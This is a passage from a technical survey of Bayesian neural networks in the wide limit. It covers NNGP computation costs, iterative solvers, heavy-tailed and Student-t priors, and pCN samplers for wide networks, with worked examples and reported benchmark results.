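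*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) extends such bounds to a broad class of architectures beyond fully connected ones. According to *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026), bounds that cover the whole random function instead of a finite list of inputs must restrict the inputs further, use a weaker measure of distance or accept a slower rate.

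### Tests on finite networks

Matthews and colleagues compared the NNGP with long Markov chain runs on networks of three hidden layers with only 50 units each. Their six datasets had between 3 and 100 training points. The two methods made similar predictions on five of them. On the sixth, which recorded the drag of yacht hulls and had the most input dimensions (six), the finite network predicted held-out data significantly better than the NNGP. On a four-point problem, the two methods' log evidences agreed to within 1. One Markov chain run with 100 points took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds. In the rejection-sampling test of Hron and colleagues, the posterior means and variances also approached those of the NNGP as the width grew.

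These datasets are tiny because sampling limited their size. Lee and colleagues instead compared the NNGP with networks trained in the ordinary way, which let them use tens of thousands of images. With ReLU, the NNGP classified 98.8% of handwritten digits correctly and the best trained network 98.6%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 55.7% and 53.1%. The NNGP's predicted variance was strongly correlated with its errors. These results support the NNGP as a predictor, but they are only indirect evidence about a finite network's posterior, because gradient training does not sample from that posterior.

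### The cost of the exact formulas

The conditioning formulas require solving a linear system with the P × P matrix A = K_D + T·I. The standard method, Cholesky factorisation, takes about P³/3 operations and requires storing the matrix. The times below assume 10¹³ double-precision operations per second and enough memory.

| Training examples P | Memory for the matrix | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
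| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0.03 seconds |
| 60,000 | 29 GB | 7 × 10¹³ | 7 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 9 hours |
| 5,000,000 | 200 TB | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 48 days |

Memory is the first obstacle to exact conditioning. After the factorisation, computing the mean at each new input takes about P operations, but computing each variance takes about P².

For convolutional networks, computing the kernel matrix can take longer than solving the system. If the network averages over positions in the image, each kernel entry depends on the covariances between every pixel of one image and every pixel of the other. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that computing the CIFAR-10 kernel for one such network, the ten-layer Myrtle network, takes around 300 GPU-hours. A standard kernel that depends only on the distance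 between images takes less than a minute, but the Myrtle kernel reduces test error from around 40% to 10%. At the same time per entry, the kernel for a million images of the same size would take about 83,000 GPU-hours. Images of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size in larger benchmarks, would multiply the work per entry by 7⁴, or 2,401.

### Approximate kernels

One remedy replaces K_D with a matrix that is easier to invert. The Nyström method builds a matrix of rank r from the kernel columns of r chosen examples, which reduces the work to about r²P operations. Random features save a similar amount of work by approximating each kernel entry with an inner product of two lists of r random numbers. The last-layer activations of a finite network with random hidden weights can serve as these features. Accuracy improves slowly as features are added. For one hidden layer of ReLU units and a prior variance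 of 1, the standard deviation of Φ is √(5/N), so 10,000 features determine the variance to within about 2%. Sketching uses random projections to shorten long feature lists while roughly preserving their inner products, and researchers have adapted it to deep neural kernels.

Adlam and colleagues used 1.6 million synthetic images to test two low-rank approximations and two that split the data into blocks. Accuracy improved with rank or block size, but even at 50,000 all four were much less accurate than a solution with the full matrix. The tests used the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient training of very wide networks. Bayesian conditioning uses a related kernel and the same linear algebra, but gives different predictions.

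### Iterative solvers

*Warm-Starting Iterative Gaussian Processes for Faster Sequential Inference* (2025) notes that sparse methods approximate the posterior itself. Iterative solvers instead keep the exact matrix and approximate the solution. The best-known solver is conjugate gradients, which solves Aa = y for the vector a by minimising ½a·Aa − a·y. Each step multiplies A by a vector, which takes about P² operations, and finds the best solution within a subspace that gains one dimension per step. If a few hundred steps suffice, the method needs far fewer than P³/3 operations.

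The number of steps depends on how widely the eigenvalues of A are spread, and the eigenvalues of neural kernels span several orders of magnitude. A preconditioner, which is an approximate inverse of A that is easy to compute, reduces this spread. Adlam and colleagues found that a preconditioner was critical for convergence, and they also needed double precision. They computed the kernel in separate blocks on many machines and stored it on disk. Because the matrix is symmetric, they needed only half of it, which took up about 100 TB for 5 million examples. By enlarging the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold with altered copies of the images, they reached 91.2% accuracy, the highest published for a kernel method at the time, compared with 96.0% for a trained Myrtle network.

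The variance needs a different technique, because a separate solve for every test input would take too long. Pathwise conditioning turns a draw f from the prior into a draw from the posterior:

f_post(x₀) = f(x₀) + k·A⁻¹(y − f_D − ζ)

Here ζ is a noise vector whose components each have variance T. Each draw needs only one linear solve for all test inputs, and the spread over many draws estimates the posterior variance. In the two-input example with covariance 0.8, y = 2 and T = 0, the formula becomes f(x₀) + 0.8·(2 − f(x₁)), which has mean 1.6 and variance 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, matching the exact posterior.

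Solvers have improved a lot since 2023. Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2025), in *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project*, repeatedly choose a random block of examples and approximately solve the equations for that block alone. They never store the full matrix. They ran the method on 331 million New York taxi rides with three GPUs, where conjugate gradients ran out of memory because the preconditioner alone needed 130 GB. Memory also limited their own run, which produced predicted means but no posterior draws. Vitale, Meanti and colleagues (2026), in *BLOKS*, address the memory problem with a preconditioner whose size does not depend on the number of examples. *gp2Scale* (2025) handles 10 million points by using kernels that are exactly zero for distant inputs, so most entries of the matrix are zero.

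These advances carry over only partly to neural networks. The taxi run used a standard kernel whose entries are quick enough to compute that the solver can recompute them as needed. Adlam and colleagues call this infeasible for convolutional kernels. Recomputation should be practical for a fully connected ReLU network, where each entry takes a few operations per layer. The sparse approach does not work for ReLU kernels, because the formula above is positive for every pair of inputs except those that point in exactly opposite directions. For convolutional kernels, evaluating the entries is therefore still the largest part of the computation.

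### Class labels

Everything so far assumes labels with Gaussian noise. For labels of +1 or −1, the usual likelihood is

p(y|f_D) = Π_μ 1/(1 + exp(−y_μ f(x_μ)))

The theorem of Hron and colleagues still applies, so the limiting posterior is the NNGP prior reweighted by this likelihood. That posterior is not Gaussian, and its normalising constant is a P-dimensional integral without a closed form. But its density has a single peak, so it is much easier to handle than a posterior over weights. There are three standard methods for approximating it.

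The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the posterior's peak, matching the curvature there. It requires solving several P × P linear systems instead of one. Expectation propagation replaces each example's likelihood factor with a Gaussian factor, and adjusts these in turn until each one gives the same mean and variance as the true factor would. Markov chain sampling converges to the exact posterior as the chain runs longer. Elliptical slice sampling, a convenient version, mixes the current outputs with a fresh draw from the prior and uses the likelihood to choose the proportions.

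The choice of approximation can matter a lot even with one training example. Suppose the label is +1 and the output has prior variance 1. The exact posterior has mean 0.41 and variance 0.83, and the Laplace approximation gives 0.40 and 0.81. If the prior variance is 25, the exact values are 3.76 and 10.9, but Laplace gives 2.29 and 8.1. The posterior in this case is strongly skewed, so its peak is far below its mean. Expectation propagation matches the exact mean and variance here, but it is only approximate with several examples.

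Many studies of neural kernels avoid the problem by treating class labels as numbers and fitting them by regression. Lee and colleagues used 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the others, and Adlam and colleagues also used numerical labels. Lee and colleagues concede that this approach is less principled. It often classifies well, but its variances describe uncertainty about the numerical label, and turning them into class probabilities requires a further assumption.

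### What the limit loses

At infinite width the random kernel has only one possible value, so the labels cannot change it. The effect of the labels fades as the network widens. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, a prior variance of 1 and an exact observation of y = 2, the mean of Φ rises by approximately 7.5/N, which is 7.5% at N = 100 and 0.075% at N = 10,000. Similarly, Hron and colleagues prove that, for networks without biases, the posterior of any fixed finite set of weights, rescaled to have prior variance 1, tends to the prior as the width grows. The network fits the data through tiny changes to a huge number of weights.

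Matthews and colleagues recall that David MacKay and Neal both pointed out, for one hidden layer, that a Gaussian process does not learn hidden features. They add that tuning a few kernel parameters is unlikely to make up for this loss. How much it matters in practice depends on the architecture. Lee and colleagues saw no clear advantage for feature learning in fully connected networks, but in the convolutional results above, the kernel scores almost five percentage points below the trained network. Other differences, such as in data augmentation, may explain some of that gap. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) studies a different scaling, in which even an infinitely wide network's posterior selects its kernel.

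The posterior variance also does not depend on the labels. In the ReLU example, it is 0.63 whether the observed label is 2 or 200, although a label of 200 would make the assumed prior variance of 1 very implausible. The variance can still be useful because it measures how far a new input is from the training inputs, and it correlates with actual errors. But it does not change when the labels are harder to fit than expected, unless someone adjusts the kernel's parameters, for example by maximising the evidence.

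In the infinite-width limit, a network's outputs are independent under the prior even though they share all their hidden units, because they are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance. With independent Gaussian label noise, the labels for one output therefore do not affect the predictions for another. At finite width they do, because the outputs share a random kernel. The prior covariance between the squares of two outputs at the same input equals the variance of Φ, which is proportional to 1/N for large N. A classification likelihood couples the outputs even in the limit, but only because it depends on their relative values, and the kernel stays fixed.

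A network can avoid these losses only if one of the conditions of the central limit theorem fails. Matthews and colleagues list three options: keeping some layers narrow, making the weights dependent on one another, or, as Neal suggested, giving the hidden units' contributions infinite variance.

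## Infinite width with heavy-tailed weights: a limit that is not Gaussian

Infinite width makes conditioning easy only when the limit is Gaussian. If the last-layer weights have infinite variance, the output is still a sum of N independent terms, but the central limit theorem no longer applies. A generalised version of the theorem says that such sums, suitably scaled, tend to a stable law instead. A symmetric stable variable X with index α between 0 and 2 and scale γ has the characteristic function

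E[exp(itX)] = exp(−γ^α |t|^α)

Setting α = 2 gives the Gaussian distribution, and α = 1 gives the Cauchy distribution. For α below 2, the probability of exceeding a large value x falls only as x^(−α), so the variance is infinite.

Now give each last-layer weight an independent stable distribution with scale γN^(−1/α). Let g_j be the vector of unit j's activations on the training inputs and x₀, and let f be the vector of outputs on the same inputs. For fixed hidden weights, the characteristic function of f is exactly exp(−γ^α · (1/N) Σ_j |t·g_j|^α). As N grows, the average over units tends to its expected value, which gives

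E[exp(i t·f)] = exp(−γ^α E|t·g|^α)

Der and Lee proved this limit in 2005 for one hidden layer. When α = 2, the exponent is quadratic in t and its coefficients form the kernel. For α below 2, the outputs have no covariance matrix, and their joint density is a (P + 1)-dimensional Fourier integral of this formula, which in general has no closed form. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (Loría and Bhadra, 2023) quotes Neal's admission from 1996: "I know of no simple way to characterize the distributions over functions".

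Neal was interested in heavy-tailed priors because individual hidden units still influence the output at infinite width, whereas in the Gaussian limit each unit's share of the output shrinks to zero. With Cauchy weights, even at infinite width, the sum of the squared last-layer weights is on average only twice the largest squared weight.

### One label and two inputs

With two inputs, we can work out the posterior by hand. Suppose the input is one-dimensional and each hidden unit outputs the sign of b + wx, either +1 or −1, where b and w are standard Gaussians. A quarter of the units change sign between x = 0 and x = 1. Let u be the contribution to f(0) from the units that do not change sign, and v that from the units that do. Then f(0) = u + v and f(1) = u − v. For α = 1 and γ = 1, u and v are independent Cauchy variables with scales 3/4 and 1/4.

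If we observe f(0) = y exactly, the prediction for f(1) has mean y/2 and variance 0.75(1 + y²). The Gaussian limit of the same network, with prior variance 1, also gives mean y/2, but its variance is 0.75 for every label. For y = 20, the stable posterior has two peaks, one near 20 with probability about 3/4 and one near −20 with probability about 1/4. A label this large almost certainly comes from one unit with a huge weight, and the remaining uncertainty is whether that unit changes sign between the two inputs.

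### A Gaussian with a random variance

Larger datasets need another representation. For every α below 2 there is a positive random variable s, itself stable with index α/2, such that

exp(−|t|^α) = E[exp(−s t²)]

The expression inside the average is the characteristic function of a Gaussian with variance 2s. A symmetric stable variable is therefore a Gaussian whose variance is random. For α = 1, 2s has the distribution of 1/z² for a standard Gaussian z, so the ratio of two independent standard Gaussians is Cauchy. At α = 2, s always equals 1.

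Loría and Bhadra apply this identity to the whole network. They use the sign activation, so that g can take only finitely many values, namely the patterns of +1 and −1 that a hyperplane can produce on the given inputs. Number these patterns r = 1, …, R, counting a pattern and its negative as one, and let q_r be the probability that a random hidden unit produces pattern τ_r. Then E|t·g|^α is the sum of q_r |t·τ_r|^α, and each term gets its own random variance. Given all the s_r, the outputs are jointly Gaussian with kernel

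Φ = 2γ² Σ_r s_r q_r^(2/α) τ_r τ_rᵀ

This kernel stays random at infinite width. When s_r is large, the function can jump across the boundary that corresponds to pattern r. In the two-input example with α = 1, the correlation between the outputs is (9s₁ − s₂)/(9s₁ + s₂), where s₂ corresponds to the units that change sign between the inputs. The correlation is 0.8 when s₂ = s₁ and −0.8 when s₂ = 81s₁. As with any random kernel, the posterior predictive is a mixture of Gaussian-process posteriors.

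### The sampler for one hidden layer

The mixture has too many random variances to integrate over directly, so Loría and Bhadra sample them with a Markov chain:

1. List the possible patterns for the training and test inputs together, and compute each q_r. With one input dimension, q_r is a difference of two arctangents divided by π. In higher dimensions it is the probability that a Gaussian vector has only positive entries, which standard software computes numerically.
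2. Draw a starting value for every s_r from its prior.
3. Visit each s_r in turn. Propose a fresh draw from the prior and accept it with probability min(1, new evidence/old evidence), where the evidence is the Gaussian formula with kernel Φ and noise variance T.
4. Update T in the same way, using a half-Cauchy prior.
5. Apply the Gaussian conditioning formulas with the current Φ, draw the test outputs, and return to step 3.

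The proposals come from the prior, so the density of s_r cancels in the acceptance probability. This helps because that density has no closed form for most α, although s_r is easy to simulate.

Each proposal changes Φ by a multiple of a single matrix τ_r τ_rᵀ, so updating the inverse and the determinant takes about P² operations instead of P³. The difficulty is that the number of patterns, only P for P points on a line, grows as P^N₀ in N₀ dimensions. With m test inputs, one sweep takes on the order of (P + m)^N₀·P² + m³ operations. In a one-dimensional test with 40 training and 100 test points, 3,000 sweeps took 24 seconds. In two dimensions, with 49 training points, 81 test points and up to 8,400 patterns, the same number of sweeps took 22 minutes. For 600 points in ten dimensions, there would be about 10²¹ patterns.

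Loría and Bhadra compared their method with two standard Gaussian processes and with a variational approximation to a 100-unit Bayesian network. On step functions with added noise, their method had the lowest error and reproduced the jumps, which the others smoothed over. Cross-validation selected α = 1.1 for a function with three jumps and α = 1.9, which is almost Gaussian, for a smooth one. These α values are better evidence for heavy tails than the comparison with other methods, because the competing Gaussian processes also used different kernels.

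The heavy-tailed model showed no clear gain on real datasets. On property prices in Taipei, its mean absolute error was 0.415, against 0.402 for the better Gaussian process, with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07. On closing values of the S&P 500 share index, the two methods tied at 0.054.

### One shared variance: the Student-t process

The posterior has a closed form if a single random variance replaces the many s_r. Caporali, Favaro and Trevisan (2025), in *Student-t Processes as Infinite-Width Limits of Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks*, keep Gaussian weights but let one unknown factor σ² multiply both the last layer's prior variance and the noise variance. Its prior is inverse-gamma, meaning that 1/σ² has a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. Write K′ and k′ for the kernel and the covariances at σ² = 1, and A′ = K′_D + I. Given σ², the infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process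 with kernel σ²K′ and temperature σ². Averaging over the posterior of σ² gives a Student-t distribution with 2a + P degrees of freedom and

mean = k′·A′⁻¹y

variance = [(2b + y·A′⁻¹y)/(2a + P − 2)] · [K′(x₀, x₀) − k′·A′⁻¹k′]

The first bracket is the posterior mean of σ², which grows with the squared size of the labels, and the second is the usual Gaussian-process variance. As an example, suppose one training input and one test input have prior variance 1 and covariance 0.8 at σ² = 1, with a = 3 and b = 2 so that σ² has prior mean 1. The second bracket is then 0.68, and the predictive variance is 0.56 for the label y = 0.5, 0.82 for y = 2 and 27.7 for y = 20. A Gaussian process with σ² fixed at 1 would give 0.68 for all three labels.

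The predicted mean is the same as for a fixed σ², because σ² multiplies both the kernel and the noise and cancels. If the noise had its own fixed variance, the mean would depend on σ² and there would be no closed form. This prior is also much less flexible than the stable one. The labels can rescale every predictive variance by the same factor, but they cannot change the correlations in the kernel, so the hidden layers learn no features.

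Caporali and colleagues prove that the posterior of a finite network approaches this limit at a rate of at least 1/√N in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their proof requires b to be more than 1.5 times the sum of the squared labels. Since y·A′⁻¹y is at most that sum, the labels supply less than a quarter of the numerator 2b + y·A′⁻¹y. The theorem therefore covers only priors that largely determine σ² in advance. In simulations with a = 3, b = 2 and widths from 1 to 128, the posteriors approached the Student-t limit, though more slowly than with a fixed variance. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also obtains Student-t processes without a random prior variance, when width and number of training examples grow together.

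### One variance per layer

Loría and Bhadra extend their approach to deep networks in *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) by changing the prior. All the weights in a layer share one positive stable factor s, except in the first layer, where each input component has its own. Every weight still has infinite variance, but the weights within a layer are no longer independent. Given the factors, the ordinary central limit theorem applies, and the ReLU recursion for the NNGP gives the kernel. There are only N₀ + L random factors, so the number of patterns is no longer a problem. The sampler again proposes each factor from its prior and accepts it according to the ratio of evidences.

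They tested the method on noisy step functions, using one hidden layer and α = 1. The table gives the root mean squared error on held-out data and, for ten inputs, the share of test points inside the 90% predictive intervals.

| Method | 1 input | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | Coverage, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stable weights (2023) | 0.52 | 0.57 | too slow | – |
| One stable factor per layer (2024) | 0.57 | 0.86 | 8.08 | 89.7% |
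| Gaussian process, Bayesian fit | 0.69 | 0.90 | 10.39 | 65.2% |
| Gaussian process, maximum likelihood | 0.77 | 1.19 | 8.32 | – |
| NNGP | 1.08 | 1.69 | 8.92 | 60.7% |

The older sampler is more accurate wherever it can run. It was also faster than the new method in one dimension (33 seconds against 181), but much slower in two (1,457 seconds against 200). With ten inputs, the new method has the lowest error by a margin smaller than the variation between random datasets, but its intervals are far better calibrated than those of the other methods.

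Sharing the factors loses part of the appeal of heavy tails, because no single hidden unit stands out any more. The model is an NNGP with a heavy-tailed prior on its weight variances. With a ReLU kernel, every function drawn from it is continuous, so it can only approximate a jump with a steep slope. The choice of test functions may also make the model look better than it is. In all three, the jumps lie on boundaries through the origin. With one input, a ReLU unit bends at x = −b/w, so a large first-layer factor moves nearly all the bends close to zero.

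Still, the labels can change which inputs matter, and this seems to help on some real data. On the yacht hull data, the method's error was 0.31, compared with 0.48 for the better standard Gaussian process and 3.88 for the NNGP. Matthews and colleagues also found that a finite network beat the NNGP on this data. On two other datasets, the method did about as well as the best Gaussian process. Depth made almost no difference on the step functions, where the error for ten inputs stayed between 8.09 and 8.11 with 2 to 15 hidden layers.

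### One variance per hidden unit

Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, study a prior that lets single units stand out in deep networks. Each hidden unit has its own random variance, shared by all its outgoing weights. Leaving out biases, the kernels in the infinite-width limit follow

K^(ℓ+1) = a·E[φ(u)φ(u)ᵀ] + Σ_j V_j φ(u_j)φ(u_j)ᵀ

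Here u and the u_j are independent Gaussian vectors with one entry per input and covariance K^(ℓ). The first term is the usual average over infinitely many small contributions, with constant weight a ≥ 0. The second is a sum over individual units whose variances V_j do not vanish as the width grows. If the square roots of the units' variances follow a half-Cauchy distribution scaled by π/N, then a = 0 and the largest variances are V_j = 4/(e₁ + … + e_j)², where the e_i are independent exponential variables with mean 1.

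Heavy tails alone do not produce the second term. In another example, the weights have tails heavier than exponential but finite variance, so the V_j disappear and the limit is an ordinary Gaussian process.

Apollonio and colleagues prove that the posterior is again a mixture of Gaussians, with each kernel reweighted by its evidence. As at finite width, the labels for one output affect the predictions for the others through the shared random kernel. This does not happen with independent stable weights, because the outputs become independent in the limit. Their proof identifying the limiting posterior requires an invertible kernel. In the half-Cauchy case, they guarantee invertibility only for linearly independent inputs, which limits the training set to at most N₀ examples.

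To compute the posterior, they draw kernels from the prior and weight each by its evidence. They tested this with three training inputs and one hidden layer, and the finite network's posterior approached the limit as the width grew from 2 to 32 units. With many training examples, a few kernels would carry almost all the weight, for the same reason that rejection sampling would accept almost no samples.

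## Samplers that get easier as the network gets wider

With Gaussian weights, a wide network's random kernel barely changes from one draw of the hidden weights to the next, so nearly all draws have almost the same evidence. Hron, Novak and colleagues use this to build a Markov chain that mixes faster as the width N grows, in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (2022). Most samplers get slower as weights are added.

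### A change of variables for the last layer

Moving the factor √(c/N) from the weights into the activations gives each weight prior variance 1. Let Ψ be the P × N matrix of last-hidden-layer activations on the training inputs, multiplied by this factor. The training outputs are then f_D = Ψw, and the random kernel on the training inputs is Φ_D = ΨΨᵀ.

For fixed hidden weights, this is Bayesian linear regression. The prior contributes −|w|²/2 to the log posterior of w, and the Gaussian likelihood contributes −|y − Ψw|²/2T. Completing the square gives a Gaussian with covariance Σ and mean w̄:

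Σ = (I + ΨᵀΨ/T)⁻¹

w̄ = ΣΨᵀy/T

This Gaussian can be very narrow in some directions. For example, in a linear network with one hidden layer, conditioned on the single example x = 1, y = 2 at T = 0.01, the posterior standard deviation of w when Φ = 1 is about 0.1 in one direction and 1 in the other N − 1. The narrow direction is parallel to the vector of hidden weights, so it turns whenever they change. A sampler that works on the weights directly therefore needs small steps in every direction.

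Hron and colleagues replace w with z = Σ^(−1/2)(w − w̄) and leave the hidden weights as they are. For any hidden weights, z is a standard Gaussian vector, so the narrow direction disappears. Integrating out w leaves the posterior of the hidden weights, which is their prior times the evidence of the kernel they produce. If the vector u collects the hidden weights and z, its posterior is

p(u|y) ∝ exp(−|u|²/2)·g(Φ_D)

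g(Φ_D) = det(Φ_D + T·I)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ y·(Φ_D + T·I)⁻¹y)

(The main text of the 2022 paper has a plus sign in this exponent, but the proof uses the correct minus sign.) The formula is exact at every width. As N goes to infinity with the data fixed, Φ_D tends to K_D and g becomes a constant, leaving only the standard Gaussian. For a very wide network, we can therefore sample approximately from the posterior without a Markov chain by drawing the hidden weights from the prior and w from its conditional Gaussian.

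### The convergence theorem

The remaining difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of two densities, which is zero only if they agree. If T > 0 and, under the prior, Φ_D converges in probability to K_D and its mean converges too, then the KL divergence from the standard Gaussian to the posterior of u tends to zero. These conditions hold for most common architectures, including convolutional and attention networks.

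The proof rests on the fact that the divergence equals

log E[g(Φ_D)] − E[log g(Φ_D)]

with both averages taken over the prior. The difference vanishes if g is constant, and for small fluctuations it is about half the variance of log g. In the linear example it is roughly 2/N, or 0.02 at N = 100.

Without the change of variables, the divergence between the prior and the posterior of the weights does not vanish as the network gets wider. In the same example it tends to 246. Hron and colleagues show that the limit always equals the divergence between the prior and posterior of the NNGP. This is compatible with their 2020 theorem that any fixed finite set of weights reverts to its prior. Each weight changes only slightly, but the changes add up over all the weights.

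Gradient-based samplers depend on the gradient of the log density, so closeness in KL divergence does not guarantee that they move easily. A second result in the 2022 paper shows that this gradient approaches that of a standard Gaussian, except in regions whose posterior probability tends to zero. The result does not rule out a chain lingering in such a region, although Hron and colleagues did not see this happen.

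### Measured gains

Their experiments used an underdamped Langevin sampler, which simulates a particle with friction and random kicks. They omitted the acceptance test but kept the steps small enough that it would have accepted more than 98% of them. The data were CIFAR-10 images with numerical class labels, and T was 0.01. They compared samplers by effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would estimate an average as precisely as the sampler's output does. The table shows roughly how much changing variables increased the effective sample size per step.

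| Network | Width | Training images P | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,024 | 256 | 50 times |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,024 | 1,024, 10,240 and 40,960 | 10 times at each size |
| Wide ResNet-20 | 128 to 512 channels | 1,024 | at least 10 times |
| Wide ResNet-20 | 128 to 512 channels | 10,240 | none |

With 256 images, the new coordinates helped at every width from 32 to 1,024, and the gain increased with width. Once the width exceeded the number of images, keeping every 25th state gave almost independent samples. With the width fixed at 512, the effective sample size fell as images were added, but it stayed above that of the ordinary sampler.

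The tenfold gain with 40,960 images is harder to explain, because the theorem does not cover the case where there are 40 times as many examples as units in a layer. The gain probably arises because the change of variables matches the last layer's conditional distribution exactly at any width. For models that are linear in their weights, Hron and colleagues estimate that it allows steps about √(P/T) times longer, or 160 times for P = 256 images at T = 0.01. This advantage does not require the kernel to be constant.

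The ResNet result is less clear because both chains may still have been far from equilibrium after 3 million steps, in which case their effective sample sizes mean little. The evidence of convergence is better for the fully connected network, where R-hat across three chains came close to 1 in the new coordinates but was still around 100 for the ordinary sampler. Hron and colleagues also ran a shorter test with a classification likelihood. The new coordinates still gave faster mixing, even though z is no longer exactly Gaussian in that case.

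### The preconditioned Crank-Nicolson step

If the posterior is nearly a standard Gaussian, a sampler can use that Gaussian to make its proposals. The preconditioned Crank-Nicolson (pCN) algorithm does so without gradients. With a step size β between 0 and 1, each iteration has two steps:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian vector ξ and propose u′ = √(1 − β²)·u + β·ξ.
2. Accept u′ with probability min(1, g(Φ′_D)/g(Φ_D)), where Φ′_D is the kernel at u′. Otherwise keep u and count it again.

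The shrinking factor makes the proposal preserve the prior. If a component of u has variance 1, the same component of u′ has variance (1 − β²) + β² = 1. The proposal is also reversible under the prior, so exp(−|u|²/2) cancels from the acceptance probability, which then depends only on g. An ordinary random walk u + βξ increases |u|² by about β² for every weight. For 237,000 weights and β = 0.1, this would multiply the prior density by about e^(−1185).

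Researchers can also run pCN on the original weights, with the likelihood in place of g. According to *Scaling Up Bayesian Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2023), the algorithm only requires the posterior to have a density relative to a Gaussian reference distribution, often the prior. But the likelihood changes sharply with the last-layer weights at any network width, whereas g becomes flat as the network widens.

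*Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti, 2024) combines pCN with the change of variables. It proves that for a fixed dataset the acceptance probability tends to 1 as the width grows, whatever the step size, because the old and new kernels both tend to K_D and the ratio of their evidences therefore tends to 1. In the linear example, even β = 1, which proposes a fresh draw from the prior, gives an acceptance rate of about 88% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 10,000. Rejection sampling from the prior in the original weights would accept only about 1.4%.

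The same theorem holds for a Langevin version, which adds a gradient term to the proposal:

u′ = [ (2 − δ)·u + 2δ·∇log g + √(8δ)·ξ ] / (2 + δ)

Without the gradient, this is the pCN proposal with β = √(8δ)/(2 + δ). Since g does not depend on z, a variant can run the chain on the hidden weights alone and draw the last layer from its conditional Gaussian.

Pezzetti and colleagues tested the samplers on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using networks with one hidden layer of 512 to 8,192 units. They used step sizes from 0.01 to 0.2 and a million steps. In the wide networks, pCN had a higher effective sample size and better convergence diagnostics than both its Langevin version and the underdamped sampler of Hron and colleagues. Every network had at least twice as many hidden units as there were training images.

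A chain can accept every proposal and still mix slowly if its step size β is small. With every proposal accepted, a million steps are worth about 10,000 independent samples of a typical coordinate at β = 0.2, but only about 25 at β = 0.01. The theorem is useful because it allows large steps in wide networks.

### When the dataset grows too

We can estimate how wide the network must be in the case of a linear network with one hidden layer, whose kernel has a Wishart distribution. Suppose the inputs are linearly independent, the labels have about the size the prior expects, T is close to zero and P is much smaller than N. Then the variance of log g is approximately P²/2N, and the log of the pCN acceptance ratio typically has size βP/√N. The posterior of u is therefore close to a standard Gaussian only if N is much larger than P², which is 65,536 for 256 examples. With the same number of examples,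 N = 8,192 and β = 0.2, the estimated acceptance rate is 78%. Label noise and strongly correlated inputs reduce the effective number of examples, so sampling should be easier for real images.

If P grows in proportion to N, the acceptance ratio falls as the network gets wider. Keeping the acceptance rate constant requires shrinking β as 1/√N, so the number of steps per independent sample grows in proportion to N. This slowdown is manageable, but it is the opposite of what the theorem guarantees for a fixed dataset.

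The sampler is easiest to use when N is far above P², but it is also least needed there. In this regime the hidden weights almost follow their prior, and the NNGP formulas give nearly the same predictions with a single linear solve. The sampler is more useful at intermediate widths, where g still varies enough for the labels to change the kernel.

Baglioni and colleagues sampled networks with P comparable to N, but their pCN runs used the original weights. These runs needed β = 0.002, and the acceptance rate was still only about 48% with five hidden layers and 27% with ten. At that step size, pCN produces about one independent sample per million steps for a weight whose posterior is as broad as its prior, before counting rejections. With 2.5 times as many examples as units per layer and at least six hidden layers, pCN showed the long, misleading plateau described earlier. A change of variables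 in the last layer might not remove this plateau, because the hidden weights keep their original coordinates. Baglioni and colleagues nevertheless expect sampling to remain feasible for N and P of 10,000 or more when the two are about equal.

McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, prove a guarantee of another kind, for one hidden layer with fixed last-layer weights of size V/N. Each hidden unit has a uniform prior over weight vectors whose absolute values sum to at most 1. They introduce a noisy copy of every hidden unit's input on every training example. Given these copies, the log density of the weights is concave, so it has a single peak. The copies themselves also have a concave log density if

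N·N₀ ≥ C·(P/T)²

where C depends on V, the activation function and the size of the labels. Samplers can handle such densities in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

A second condition in their theorem requires N to be less than P/T divided by a logarithm, so the extra parameters must come from the input dimension. For V = 1 and labels no larger than 1, C is at least about 480. With 100 examples and T = 1, the theorem allows at most five hidden units, and with five units the inputs must have nearly a million components. McDonald and Barron acknowledge that they could not combine fast sampling with their guarantees of statistical accuracy.

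### Computation per step and later work

The change of variables adds little to the computation. Hron and colleagues factorise one N × N matrix as UᵀU = T·I + ΨᵀΨ, with U upper triangular, and compute

w = U⁻¹[ (Uᵀ)⁻¹Ψᵀy + √T·z ]

This w has the right mean and covariance, and the product of U's diagonal entries gives the determinant in g. Forming the matrix takes about PN² operations, and factorising it takes about N³/3. For N = 1,024 and P = 40,960, forming it takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations and factorising it about 4 × 10⁸, while running the three-layer network once on all the images takes 2 × 10¹¹. In the reported timings, a step took at most 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one. When N is much larger than P, an equivalent formula with a P × P matrix takes about P³ operations instead of N³.

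The larger obstacle is that every step uses the whole dataset, because Ψ has a row for each training example and g depends on all of them. The 2022 experiments made millions of full passes through 40,960 images, while larger benchmarks contain millions of images. The recent samplers that use small batches avoid full passes.

*Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the pCN proposal but changes the prior. The prior variances shrink from one hidden unit to the next, so that the sum of the squared weights stays finite even at infinite width. The units are therefore no longer interchangeable, and the first few can keep a noticeable influence on the output no matter how many others follow. The paper applies the Langevin version of pCN directly to the weights, without the data-dependent change of variables.

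## Yaida's expansion: a slightly non-Gaussian prior, then Bayes' rule

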